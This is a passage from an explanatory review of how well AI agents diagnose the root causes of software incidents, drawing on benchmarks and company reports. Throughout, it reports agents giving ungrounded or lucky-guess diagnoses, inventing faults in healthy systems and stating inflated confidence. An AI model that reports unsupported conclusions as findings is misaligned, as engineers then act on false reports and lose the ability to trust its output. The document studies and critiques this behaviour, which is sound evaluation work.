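The last two figures differ by 14.5 percentage points, so in about one in five of the cases where an agent named a correct service, it had no verified path from that service to the symptom. These are ungrounded diagnoses. The much larger gap between 76.0% and 20.7% means that agents usually found part of the answer but missed another cause or added a wrong one.

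An ungrounded diagnosis can mislead a reader because it names the right service. Suppose an agent reports that delivery-price caused the shop's outage because its database was slow. The engineer sees delivery-price restarting and takes the report as confirmed. She moves the database to a faster machine and restarts delivery-price so that it will connect to the new one. The errors stop because the restart clears the memory and the evening rush ends. Everybody now believes the slow database was to blame, but the actual cause remains, since the memory limit is still half what it was. If the engineer tracks how often the agent is right, she will record a success and trust its next diagnosis more than she should.

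#### Lucky guesses

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2026) describes a similar problem in data pipelines, the programs that turn a company's raw records into tables and reports. In its example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when the true figure is $127 million. A table of exchange rates is supplying the previous day's rates, and the error has spread through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard. Two agents both blame the exchange-rate table, but one examined the rates and payments and followed the connections between the tables, while the other guessed after reading the dashboard figure and a log.

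Kwok and colleagues call a correct answer a lucky guess if the agent inspected less than half of the evidence on the benchmark's accepted path. They ran seven models twice on each of 64 tasks.

| Model | Correct answers | Lucky guesses as a share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 19.0% |
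| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than three times as many tasks as Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lucky guesses made up almost the same share of each model's correct answers. A higher score on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean an agent's correct answers are better supported.

All 75 lucky guesses were among the 326 correct answers to problems that produced an explicit error, and none were among the 105 correct answers to problems like the revenue figure, where a number was wrong but nothing failed. An error message often reveals the cause. In a pilot test with a renamed column, the message included the missing column's name, and GPT-5 got every case right even though 92% of its answers counted as lucky guesses. When Kwok and colleagues made the symptom description vaguer, the agents guessed less and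 were right less often.

"Lucky" may be too harsh a word for an agent that draws the obvious conclusion from an informative error message, as an engineer might well do. The benchmark also accepts only one path, and in 7 of the 64 tasks an agent could follow the shortest route to the cause and still fall below the threshold. Conversely, an agent that opened every table on the path may have ignored what it found. The true share of unsupported answers could therefore be higher or lower than the average of 18%.

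### Whether the design or the model is at fault

When a company's agent keeps writing false diagnoses, Kim and colleagues favour changing the software around the model over switching to a better model. The five models they studied came from different companies and differed in price and ability, yet all often misread data and skipped evidence. Since the models had only the software in common, the researchers concluded that it was the main problem.

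That argument has a gap, because the models are all language models and may share weaknesses for that reason. A better test keeps the model the same and changes the software. Lu and colleagues did this with nine agent designs, all running the model Qwen3.5-Plus, and then tried a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in one of the designs. Each of the ten combinations diagnosed the same 500 failures, for 5,000 runs in total. The failures came from a benchmark introduced in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (2025), which argues that older benchmarks were too simple and might overstate how well diagnostic methods work. This table shows some of the results.

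| Agent design | Model | Named a correct service |
|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen3.5-Plus | 42.6% |
| RCA-agent | Qwen3.5-Plus | 46.6% |
| TaskWeaver | Qwen3.5-Plus | 65.2% |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.2% |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5-Plus | 79.6% |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% |

The same model did 33 percentage points better in Claude Code than in RCA-agent, the software that Kim and colleagues studied. This is good evidence that they were right about that particular software. According to Lu and colleagues, RCA-agent commits to a diagnosis as soon as it can produce one, while the most successful designs keep asking new questions as evidence comes in. Those designs are general tools for research or programming, and they did better than all five designs made specifically for diagnosing incidents. They also investigated for longer. Claude Code used about four times as much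 text per incident as RCA-agent, so some of its advantage may come from the extra investigation rather than its structure.

Changing the model made a smaller difference, 10.8 points, but still halved the number of wrong answers. The difference was largest for some of the hardest failures. When the fault was four steps away from the symptom, ThinkDepth.ai found it in 66.0% of cases with Qwen and 96.8% with Sonnet.

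These results don't show whether design or model matters more in general, because Lu and colleagues compared nine designs but only two models, both fairly strong. The choice of model matters more when the range of models is wider. On RCA Bench, where Edge Delta gives every model the same data and tools, GPT-OSS 120B, one of Kim and colleagues' five models, scores 0.465 out of 1 and GPT-6 Astra scores 1.000. Results with RCA-agent also varied by model. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.6 used it to solve nearly three times as many OpenRCA failures as Kim and colleagues' best model did.

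Some vendors now think that models are good enough. Coroot's *Hard part of AI root cause analysis is no longer the model* makes this case, arguing that people often blame a model for a bad answer when the software never gave it the right data. Coroot sells monitoring software, so the conclusion suits its business, but the perfect scores on RCA Bench support it for simple incidents. Cascading failures are harder to diagnose. In Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench*, one overloaded resource, such as a shared database, disturbs many services at once, and a careless agent will blame whichever service shows the most symptoms. GPT-6 Astra leads that ranking too, but scores only 0.726.

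#### A better model makes different mistakes

Lu and colleagues read all 154 of ThinkDepth.ai's failed runs, 104 with Qwen and 50 with Sonnet. Qwen's typical failure was never checking the resources of a specific component, such as the memory of one server, which happened in 63.5% of its failed runs and 34.0% of Sonnet's. Sonnet usually checked the telemetry but misread what it meant for the two services at either end of a call. This misreading occurred in 86.0% of Sonnet's failed runs and 61.5% of Qwen's, and could lead the agent to mistake the service that made the call for the one that failed to answer. The shop's agent made this mistake when it blamed the courier for requests that delivery-price never sent.

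Sonnet still made this mistake in fewer runs, 43 compared with 64, because it failed much less often overall. But a diagnosis that cites the right measurements and reverses their meaning is probably harder for an engineer to catch than one that leaves out an obvious check, so the errors that remain as models improve may take more skill to find.

The stronger model was also hardly better at explaining its correct answers. Lu and colleagues scored how well each agent reconstructed the links along which the fault had spread, from 0 (no links) to 1 (a perfect map). Among runs that named a correct service, ThinkDepth.ai scored 0.66 with Qwen and 0.67 with Sonnet. DataTrace showed a similar pattern, in which better answers did not come with much better support.

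#### Bad instructions and missing knowledge

An agent can also fail because its instructions are wrong. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* describes a GPT-5.2 agent that followed a fixed five-step procedure. One step was to prefer the component that became abnormal first. This plausible rule can mislead the agent because the first minutes of an OpenRCA window often contain anomalies left over from the previous fault.

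The agent solved 11 of 78 failures with the procedure and 22 without it. When the researchers removed only the rule about the earliest problem, it solved 19. Each result comes from a single set of runs and could be partly due to chance. Still, a team that writes detailed instructions for its agent should test whether the agent does better without them.

The larger and better-established gain came from knowledge about particular faults. The researchers had a model compare the agent's failed diagnoses with the correct answers and write rules for telling faults apart. With those rules, an agent working on a second copy of the same system solved 28 of the 78 failures, compared with 11 without them. In 69 of the 70 failures used to write the rules, the faulty component had shown abnormal measurements that the agent could have used, so missing data was rarely the problem.

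This may explain why Kim and colleagues' warnings failed. Telling an agent not to misread data doesn't tell it what the data means. A specific rule would have helped the shop's agent more. For example, if the courier is responding at normal speed but getting few requests, delivery-price has probably stopped sending them. Such a rule only works for faults that someone already understands.

Developers can also train a model to investigate more thoroughly. Kwok and colleagues tried this with a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Two methods that trained it on fixed sets of examples made it less accurate and raised the share of lucky guesses among its correct answers from 16% to about half. The researchers attribute this to correct answers being labelled the same whether or not the agent had investigated. When they let the model practise and rewarded it for inspecting the relevant evidence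 before reaching a correct answer, lucky guesses fell to 5% and accuracy rose from 29% to 37%.

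## What happens when agents see less

Researchers have tested how much agents depend on evidence by giving them vaguer problem reports, withholding source code and removing details from telemetry. Accuracy usually falls. Engineers need to know at least as much whether the agent then says it can't tell or writes a confident diagnosis anyway.

### Vague reports and missing code

An on-call engineer often starts with little more than a complaint that the site is slow. In *ORCA-Bench*, Gong, Choi and colleagues built 1,079 tasks to reproduce this situation. They ran an online shop of 19 microservices for six days, which produced more than 50 gigabytes of telemetry. Agents can search the telemetry with the same tools engineers use, and can also read the shop's source code. The tasks differ in how precisely the report describes the problem, how long the fault goes unnoticed, and how many faults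 overlap.

Of the five frontier models tested, the best found every root cause in 25.3% of medium-difficulty incidents. On the hardest tasks, which began with reports as vague as "users are reporting site issues", the best score was 10%. The scores may be low partly because agents had to find every cause. If an incident has two unrelated faults and an agent finds each half the time, it will find both only a quarter of the time.

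Without the source code, every model's accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points, and most models invented causes more often. Telemetry records what a program did, but the code can show why. In the fictional shop, a trace shows checkout calling delivery-price three times, and the code would show that checkout repeats every failed request twice, however busy the other service is. A company can close this gap fairly easily by letting its agent read the code. More data doesn't always help. Riddell and colleagues found that removing traces often improved weaker models' diagnoses, though those models couldn't choose what to look up.

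The weakest model in ORCA-Bench proposed an implausible root cause in about 40% of investigations. Traversal's summary of the results doesn't define "implausible" or name the five models, so the figure is hard to compare with error rates elsewhere.

Traversal developed the benchmark with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, and low scores for general-purpose models support its case for buying specialised software. Traversal argues that agents would do even worse at real companies, where systems are larger and much of the knowledge is undocumented. The point about size is reasonable, but a company can also give its agent runbooks and old incident reviews, which the agents in the benchmark didn't have, so real performance could be better or worse.

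### When nothing is wrong

Some ORCA-Bench tasks contain no injected fault, so the correct answer is that there is no incident. *DevOps-Gym* (2026), a benchmark for software operations, also includes healthy systems among its monitoring tasks. Benchmarks in which something is always broken can't show whether an agent checks that a reported problem exists or assumes it does.

*FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated computer networks. Three agents were given a ticket, a user's written report of a problem, and tools for inspecting the network. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the researchers had confirmed that the network was healthy. In one of these, the user reported that an office's gateway, its link to the rest of the network, kept dropping out at random, but the gateway was stable and answered every test message.

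Claude Code reported a fault in 11% of the healthy networks on which it reached a verdict. A simple agent running GPT-5 did so in 16%, and SADE, an agent designed for network problems, in 24%. In these failed runs, the agents typically disproved the user's complaint, then kept searching until they found a harmless oddity and presented it as the root cause. Such a search often finds something because, as Cook argues, complex systems always contain flaws.

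SADE used the same model as Claude Code, with added procedures for investigating particular types of fault. Tseng and colleagues think these procedures gave it more possible causes to blame. Yet a language model that graded the agents' reasoning on healthy networks rated SADE's the highest of the three, partly because SADE based its claims on observations it had actually made. An engineer who checked only that a diagnosis cited real measurements could easily accept a false alarm.

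The researchers then rewrote the 72 tickets in different styles without changing the networks. This table shows how often the three agents together reported a nonexistent fault, as a share of the runs in which they reached a verdict.

| How the user wrote the ticket | False faults |
|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 17% |
| Non-technical, certain of a cause | 16% |
| Non-technical, apologetic, suggests no cause | 31% |
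| Non-technical, suspects a cause but is unsure | 35% |
| The same unsure ticket without names or addresses | 47% |

Users who confidently made a wrong claim did less harm than users who were vague. An agent can test whether a particular gateway is failing and reject the claim if it isn't, but no single test can rule out a fault somewhere in the network. Wrong claims also did little harm when the network did have a fault, with agents averaging 0.96 out of 1 when the ticket blamed a healthy device and 0.93 when the ticket was accurate.

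Claude Code's results depended most on how the tickets were worded. With the vaguest tickets, it used up its 20 turns without answering in 49% of runs and reported a false fault in 74% of the rest, so it correctly found no fault in only about 13% of runs, compared with 82% for the technical tickets. SADE's rate of false faults varied less, from 20 to 34% of its answers depending on the ticket style. The better choice between the two therefore depends on who writes a company's tickets.

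Tseng and colleagues wrote the tickets themselves, and real users may write differently. Still, the result suggests that asking whoever reports a problem for the time, the page and the exact error message before the agent starts would be an easy improvement.

Agents also invent incidents in microservices. In *Causely*, Dalal, Sara and colleagues (2026) asked four agents three questions each about a test shop that was working normally. Codex and one version of HolmesGPT, an agent built for operations work, each described an incident in two of their three answers, and the other two agents described none. Twelve answers are too few to estimate a rate, but they show how agents come to invent incidents.

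- Codex, asked for the root cause of an incident that had not happened, found old connection errors in checkout's logs and traced them to a restart 74 minutes earlier.
- HolmesGPT tried to test its connection to checkout, but the test failed because the agent's working folder lacked a program it needed. It concluded that checkout was down and described the effects on several other services.

All four agents spent more time and read more text on the healthy shop than on one with a real fault, and Claude Code read about seven times as much. Dalal and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stopping point, since an agent that hasn't found a fault can always run another query. They work for Causely, whose product can explicitly report to an agent that it has detected no active root cause. With access to the product, HolmesGPT stopped inventing incidents, and Codex invented them in one answer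 instead of two.

An agent that always finds a cause is dangerous because its diagnoses are no longer evidence that anything is broken. Suppose the online shop's agent investigates 100 alerts, of which only 20 come from real faults, and correctly diagnoses 18 of those. If it also reports a fault in 17% of the other 80 cases, it produces about 14 false diagnoses, so nearly half of its 32 reports describe faults that don't exist. If it reported a cause every time, at least 80 of its 100 reports would be false. Engineers who acted on the false reports would change healthy components, which can cause a real incident, but if they learned to ignore the agent, they would miss its 18 correct diagnoses.

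A company could tell its agent when to stop investigating by listing the measurements that should be normal when the shop is working. If they are all normal, the agent would report that it found no visible fault. It should not report that the system is healthy, because a small fault may be missing from the shop's 5% sample of traces.

### Evidence that was absent and evidence that went unused

An agent can miss a cause because the decisive evidence never existed, because an earlier step filtered it out, or because the agent had the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* tries to distinguish these cases using the OpenRCA failures and GPT-5.2.

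The researchers first prepared the telemetry, because a half-hour window can contain about two gigabytes. For each metric, a program used the whole day's data to decide which readings were abnormal and kept only those. The agent also received a description of the system that covered which machines ran services, what data to use for each kind of fault and how to name components. The agent could still look up logs and traces.

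All this preparation made little difference by itself. The original OpenRCA agent solved 74 of the 335 failures, and the agent with prepared data solved 79. The new agent did better on the telecom system and one copy of the online market, slightly worse on the other copy, and the same on the bank. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the data because the agents also differed in other ways, including the five-step procedure that had misled the new agent. Without that procedure, the new agent solved 41 of the 148 market failures, up from 23, while the original agent solved 21. Prepared data may therefore help more than the first comparison suggests, if the instructions don't lead the agent to misuse it.

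Hand-written rules for telling faults apart also helped. With these rules added to the procedure, the agent solved 116 of the 335 failures, but the researchers had written many of the rules after studying some of the same failures.

To find out where the agent went wrong, the researchers gave a second agent the correct answers for 70 market failures. It tried to build a chain of evidence leading to each answer, then compared that chain with the first agent's reasoning.

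| What the agent had to name | Correct | Wrong, evidence present | Wrong, no evidence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 33 | 36 | 1 |
| Type of fault | 16 | 46 | 8 |
| Start time | 31 | 38 | 1 |

By this count, the evidence was present for 120 of the 130 errors. In one failure, the shipping service was reading 2,410 megabytes from disk, but the agent noted only that the reads were "very large" and did not record the figure. It recorded 15.5 megabytes for the checkout service, and blamed checkout because its trouble had started earlier. When the researchers gave the agent a rule about how much reading counts as abnormal, it compared the two figures and found the right answer.

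The system may have recorded the evidence even in cases listed under "no evidence found." In one such case, the shop's cart service was resending lost network packets. The prepared data contained 253 abnormal readings for the service, but none measured resent packets. The researchers blame the program's single threshold for all the machines, not the telemetry, for hiding the signal. Filters need some limit, but raising it from the 90th percentile to the 99th reduced the share of useful signals that survived from about 93% to 80%.

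The audit probably understates how often evidence was missing, because the second agent already knew the answer. Two site reliability engineers checked a sample and mostly agreed with the labels, but they also knew the answers, as did the engineers who checked OpenRCA's recorded causes. Traversal's complaint that some OpenRCA failures have no identifiable cause could therefore be correct even where the audit found evidence.

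An agent can also make available evidence look absent. Lu and colleagues describe agents that abandoned a whole source of data after a query failed or returned nothing. A reader of the final diagnosis might conclude that the logs were empty when the agent had only misspelled a service's name. The evidence an agent does read can also mislead it, because outsiders can influence some of the text in logs.

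Each problem needs a different repair. Engineers can add a missing measurement, loosen a filter that discards too much, or give the agent a rule for interpreting evidence it misreads. An audit like this one is a practical way to choose between these repairs, because after an incident review the company knows the cause and can check whether its agent could have found it.

### Whether agents say that they cannot tell

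Testing whether a model declines to answer when it should requires cases that are certain to have no answer. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) creates such cases from artificial records of AI agents at work. In each failed run, one component selects the wrong record, such as the wrong customer order, and later components correctly apply the update to it. The models have to find the step that selected the wrong record.

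With the full record, four of the five models found the exact step in 85 to 97% of failures, and Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 34%. When the researchers hid what each component had selected, no model found the right step in any failure. The models could have answered that the evidence was insufficient, but in 98% of cases they blamed the later step where the wrong selection took effect. This resembles an agent blaming the service where an error first appears because nobody recorded the decision that led to it.

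Zhu and Pu then paired failures that had different origins but gave the model exactly the same text once some details were hidden, so no model could determine which origin was correct. They instructed the models to decline in such cases. The table shows how often each model named an origin anyway, first with those instructions and then with an added instruction to rule out the alternatives before answering.

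| Model | Basic instructions | Told to rule out alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

These figures come from records that kept many details. When the researchers left only a few, all five models declined every time. The models could recognise a shortage of evidence, but several treated a large amount of evidence as sufficient even though none of it favoured one origin over the other, as with the hundred uninformative queries in the cache example. This is more worrying than failing to recognise a shortage would be, because incidents usually produce a lot of telemetry.

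The instruction to rule out alternatives worked for three of the models, perhaps because it is more specific than the general warnings that failed to help in Kim and colleagues' experiment. It also made them decline more often when the evidence did identify the origin. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of declining these answerable cases rose from 24% to 34%, which cancelled most of the benefit. Claude Opus 5 declined fewer than 1% of them under either instruction. A company should measure how often an agent declines answerable cases as well as how often it gives unsupported answers, because an agent could avoid every unsupported answer by always declining.

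The models in this test read a fixed record and couldn't request more data. An agent in a live system could run more queries, so it needs a way to decide whether another is worthwhile. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that breaks each hypothesis into claims and looks for evidence for and against them. It can end an investigation as resolved, provisionally resolved, in need of more evidence, or stalled. A stalled report still gives the leading hypothesis, the alternatives, the conflicts between them and the next checks to make, so an engineer can continue the investigation.

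The system reached a full or provisional conclusion in 62 of 66 real incidents, compared with 65 for a version without the claim-checking. Its answers scored 57.7 out of 100 for quality, compared with 51.0. The small drop in conclusions may reflect better judgement about when to stop, as Bi and colleagues believe. But the system probably still reaches conclusions too often, since it did so in 94% of incidents and its answers scored below 60.

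A simpler safeguard is to reject reports that lack basic evidence. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that can't submit a diagnosis of a repeatedly crashing program until it has checked the program's state and read its logs. It is also instructed to write "Unknown" when it has no evidence for a value. The agent named the correct cause in all ten test incidents, so the test provides little evidence of how it behaves when the cause can't be found. Requiring a minimum of evidence would catch an agent that guesses from the alert alone, but not one that has read all the required logs and still can't tell two causes apart.

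### What a stated confidence is worth

Many agents can attach a confidence level to a diagnosis, which would express doubt more flexibly than declining to give a diagnosis. The confidence level is useful as a probability only if the agent is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the diagnoses it rates 80% likely are correct.

Research on this problem in incident diagnosis began with older models such as GPT-4. *PACE-LM* (2023) used it to estimate how much confidence each predicted root cause of a cloud incident deserved. The paper noted that calibration is difficult partly because the tools that predict root causes might vary between services and over time. A correction designed for one tool may therefore not work for its replacement.

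More recent measurements from other tasks show considerable overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict their own success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before starting tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates from a standard review of the finished work, although the differences weren't always significant. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs produced the best-calibrated estimates.

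*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that all three methods it tested produced confidence above the actual success rate. It suggests this may happen because an agent tends to defend an answer it has already chosen. If incident agents behave the same way, an engineer should ask for a confidence estimate from a separate agent that is trying to find mistakes, rather than the one that wrote the diagnosis.

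Confidence figures that are too high can still be useful for ranking diagnoses. If diagnoses marked 95% are correct more often than those marked 70%, engineers can check the 70% ones first. A company can also correct the figures using its own records. If only 30 of 50 diagnoses marked 90% were right, it can treat the next one marked 90% as about 60% likely to be right.

That correction needs more data than most teams have. To measure a success rate of around 80% to within 10 percentage points, a company would need about 60 diagnoses at that level of confidence, each with an independently verified cause. A team with five serious incidents a month would take at least a year to collect them, and would have to start again whenever it changed the model.

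## What companies report from live use

An agent working in a company's systems can use evidence that most benchmarks leave out, such as deployment records and notes on earlier incidents. But the company chooses which results to measure and publish, and outsiders can rarely check them.

### Systems that rank suspects

In June 2024, Meta published an early result from a system that searched thousands of recent code changes for the one behind a failure. Fixed rules narrowed the changes to a few hundred, and a small language model trained on Meta's past investigations ranked those. Meta's engineers tested the system on old investigations in its main web codebase, using only the information available when each one began. The responsible change was among the top five suggestions 42% of the time. The system ran no queries of its own and considered only code changes, so it could not identify other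 causes, such as a traffic spike or a full disk.

Atlassian, which makes the project-management software Jira, described a newer system in an article that CNCF (2026), an industry body for cloud software, published in August. This system isn't an agent yet either. When an incident starts, it selects the services that the failing feature depends on and looks for unusual metrics, traces and logs in each. It then groups anomalies that occur within about five minutes of each other and scores each group by how close together they are:

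(1 / *N*(*N* − 1)) × Σ exp(−|*tᵢ* − *tⱼ*| / *τ*)

Here *N* is the number of anomalies, *tᵢ* and *tⱼ* are the times of two of them, and *τ* is a constant that engineers choose. The formula averages over all pairs. Two simultaneous anomalies score 1. If *τ* is five minutes, two anomalies two minutes apart score 0.67.

In the fictional shop, the image service slowed down two minutes before the checkout alert, so the pair would get that 0.67 even though the image service had nothing to do with the failure. Atlassian's engineers also found that timing alone produces too many suspects, so they use a map of which services call which. When a service and one it calls both have problems, the system ranks the called service as the more likely origin if its problems began first. This would rule out the image service, because checkout doesn't call it. But a similar preference for the earliest problem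 misled an agent on OpenRCA, and Atlassian doesn't report how often its top suspect is correct.

Atlassian's system publishes a confidence score with each hypothesis. In the company's example, it blames a payment service with a confidence of 0.87. That number is a weighted sum of the timing score and a score for the path between the services, so it doesn't mean that 87% of such hypotheses are correct. Responders can accept, reject or refine each hypothesis, and Atlassian could use their verdicts to measure how often hypotheses with a given score are correct. Those verdicts might be hasty, though, because Atlassian says the evidence in its reports lets responders validate a hypothesis in seconds. In that time they can confirm that a trace exists, but probably not that the fault spread as described.

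Atlassian's system runs once per incident. The company is exploring an agent that could request more telemetry and revise its hypotheses.

### The Kiro team's investigation

Amazon uses an AI agent to help diagnose incidents in Kiro, its AI coding tool. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how the agent helps the team that runs the servers between Kiro's users and the AI models.

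At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one model's responses were stalling partway through. The monitoring system opened a ticket, and a dispatcher program started an agent. The agent measured the problem, classified it, ruled out other explanations and posted a diagnosis on the ticket, linking each claim to the query behind it. This took 13 minutes and 35 seconds.

The diagnosis still left two possible causes: a bug in production or a problem with scaling capacity. The agent recommended a next step, and the on-call engineer had to decide whether to escalate the problem or deal with the bug. Somarouthu's account stops at this decision, so it is good evidence that the agent can quickly write a useful brief, but not that it found the cause. He calls the diagnosis "defensible", which seems fair. He also writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, but it could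 only rule out the ones it had considered.

An investigation from the previous week is better evidence of diagnostic skill. An alarm on another new model looked like a capacity shortage affecting the whole model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the team's cells, which are isolated groups of servers. (Somarouthu adds that the other cells had no errors, so perhaps the remaining 3.5% couldn't be matched to a cell.) A shortage across the whole model should have produced errors in every cell, so this was strong evidence against that explanation. The agent then checked whether the cells had unequal quotas, which exposed a bug in another system that they depended on. An engineer could have done the same, but probably not across dozens of accounts in the middle of a weekend night.

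The agent can read logs, tickets, code reviews, deployment pipelines and Slack messages, and it has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of its tool calls only read data and that the team can put controls on the rest. That percentage doesn't show how much damage the other calls could do. In an investigation of 200 calls, about six would do more than read, and a single bad change can cause an outage. The read-only credentials are a stronger safeguard because they block changes to the AWS accounts whatever the agent tries.

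For ambiguous decisions, the system queries models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to collect more evidence. This is sensible because disagreement is a warning that is easy to get, even when the models all read the same incomplete data. Agreement based on such data is little reason to trust a diagnosis, as with the five agents in the cache example.

### Learning from earlier diagnoses

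The Kiro agent has 107 playbooks, each for one kind of situation, and reads a playbook in full only when a ticket matches it. After an unfamiliar incident, it drafts a new playbook or an addition to an old one for engineers to review. The system also keeps closed tickets in a searchable archive for later investigations and adds engineers' corrections to the instructions for every future session.

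Somarouthu reports one failure of this process, in which the part that captures lessons accepted whatever text was pending. A false lesson could mislead the agent in every later investigation, whereas a false diagnosis misleads the people working on one ticket. The diagnoses that result from a false lesson could then enter the archive and seem to confirm it.

The team has recorded hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs. Engineers correct only the errors they notice, so these figures don't show that the error rate is low.

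*SuperDRI*, by Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, describes an agent Microsoft built to help engineers who are on call for its cloud databases. Language models extracted problems, actions and causal links from more than 1,300 incident records covering a year, and the researchers combined these into a graph with over 10,000 nodes. When a new incident begins, the agent finds the most relevant part of the graph, chooses the most promising actions there, and writes and runs the necessary queries. The queries are read-only and run with the permissions of the engineer who asked for help, so the agent can't see anything the engineer couldn't.

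One component runs the queries and passes only its findings, not the raw results, to the component that directs the investigation. This keeps the amount of text manageable, but Kim and colleagues found that a similar arrangement in RCA-agent hid mistakes.

In a test on 61 past incidents that weren't in the graph, the agent "reached mitigation" in more than 90%. The agent's diagnostic queries can't repair anything, so this presumably means it found a suitable action to recommend. On average, 2.39 of the agent's actions per incident matched the experts' actions.

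*GraphMind* (Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same design and a more thorough evaluation. The researchers compared it on 93 past incidents with a similar agent that searched summaries of old incidents instead of a graph, and experts rated the results without knowing which system had produced them. The graph-based agent reached mitigation more often and made up less information. They also followed live conversations over 12 weeks, and 97% of the scored conversations gave "actionable" results.

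GraphMind strengthens the paths that worked before. It gives each investigation a quality score *Q* between 0 and 1, based on a language model's opinion of its usefulness, how well the evidence supports it, and the user's rating if there is one. If *Q* is at least 0.8, each step of the investigation gains a weight of

*Q* / *n*

where *n* is the number of steps. Steps with more weight are more likely to come up in future investigations, and all weights fade over time so that the system can adapt to changes.

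An investigation with a score of 0.9 adds 0.18 to each step if it took five steps, but only 0.09 if it took ten. This rewards efficiency, but it could also reward an agent for stopping too early, which was the most common gap Wang and colleagues found when they read transcripts from Cloud-OpsBench. The method seems to help so far, since Zhu and colleagues report that it reduced the rate of invented claims by 26%. However, a convincing false diagnosis could also earn a high score, which would make its path more likely to be used again.

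The graph can also repeat old mistakes. If an engineer blamed the wrong component in an incident record, the graph will include that error. To check how accurately the system reads these records, experts marked up 30 of them by hand. Every causal link the system extracted agreed with the experts' markup, and it missed only 5% of the links they had found. This shows that the system copies engineers' explanations accurately, but it doesn't show that the explanations were true.

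### A broken cache mistaken for a capacity shortage

Anthropic's engineers have as much access to Claude as anyone, and one of their jobs is to keep it running. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk at the QCon London software conference in March 2026, Palcuie said that Claude doesn't fix Anthropic's incidents. If it could, he said, his team might not need to hire so many people. He still turns to Claude before his dashboards because he considers it superhuman at collecting and searching data.

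Palcuie's best example is from New Year's Eve, when Claude Opus 4.5 began returning more server errors than usual. He asked Claude to investigate, having already written it a guide to how a request travels through Anthropic's systems. A company-wide file also listed where to find data. Claude traced the errors to a fault in the code that processes images. The code had been live for weeks without causing trouble, so Claude looked at three of the failing requests, then at who was sending them. About 200 accounts had, at roughly the same time, started sending requests with exactly 22 images. They belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with the same style of email address, and the other 3,800 had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud.

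Palcuie said he would have looked only at the errors and reported a bug to another team. He would not have called in the people who handle account abuse, so the extra queries changed who responded. Both explanations were true, since the code had a bug and the fraudulent accounts triggered it. Fixing only one problem would have left the other.

Claude did worse with a failure that happens often at Anthropic. A language model writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To avoid processing the whole conversation again for every token, the servers keep intermediate results in a cache. If they lose the cache, they must suddenly reprocess many prompts. On Palcuie's graph of such an incident, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and then both fall together. Whenever he showed Claude a graph like this, it answered that requests had increased and that Anthropic needed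 more servers.

He had corrected this mistake six or seven times. He said that adding the explanation to Claude's standing instructions would fix this case, but that Claude would still confuse correlation with causation in 99 others. A new colleague reading the diagnosis would probably believe it, and the team might add servers instead of repairing the cache.

Claude mistakenly treated the graph as enough to identify the cause, though a real rise in traffic could look the same. Counting the requests from users would be a useful check. If that number is steady while the work inside the system doubles, the extra work is coming from the system itself. Palcuie already knew to suspect the cache because he had seen the same outage many times.

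Palcuie found similar problems when Claude wrote incident reviews. He gives it the chat messages, the meeting transcript and a template, and gets a readable, convincing account that he considers about 80% complete. But Claude tends to attribute the incident to one root cause, and it lacks the history of the system, such as why nobody tested the backup database. He urges engineers not to share these reviews until someone has checked them, because he has seen unchecked documents spread through a company and erode what people know to be true.

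His team now tells Claude to insert a to-do for a human wherever it is uncertain, and a review becomes official only after people have dealt with every to-do. This is easy to do and probably useful, but it won't catch errors that Claude makes with confidence, such as the cache diagnosis.

Palcuie's evidence is one engineer's experience with models available by early 2026, and newer models may make the mistake less often. But he works for the company that sells the models and has little reason to exaggerate their failures.

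### A cause that Claude could test

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described a much more successful investigation. A routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of AI training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little written context and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time and isolated an obscure debugging flag that was triggering the crash. It also reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken a person two to three days.

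A newer model may explain part of the difference, but this cause was also much easier to test. Claude could change each setting separately, and a job either crashed or kept running. Thousands of jobs were failing, so it had plenty of examples. The jobs were internal, so a failed test did not affect customers. In the case of the lost cache, Palcuie asked about a graph of an incident that had already ended. To test that diagnosis directly, Claude would have had to empty the cache on purpose, which could have caused another outage.

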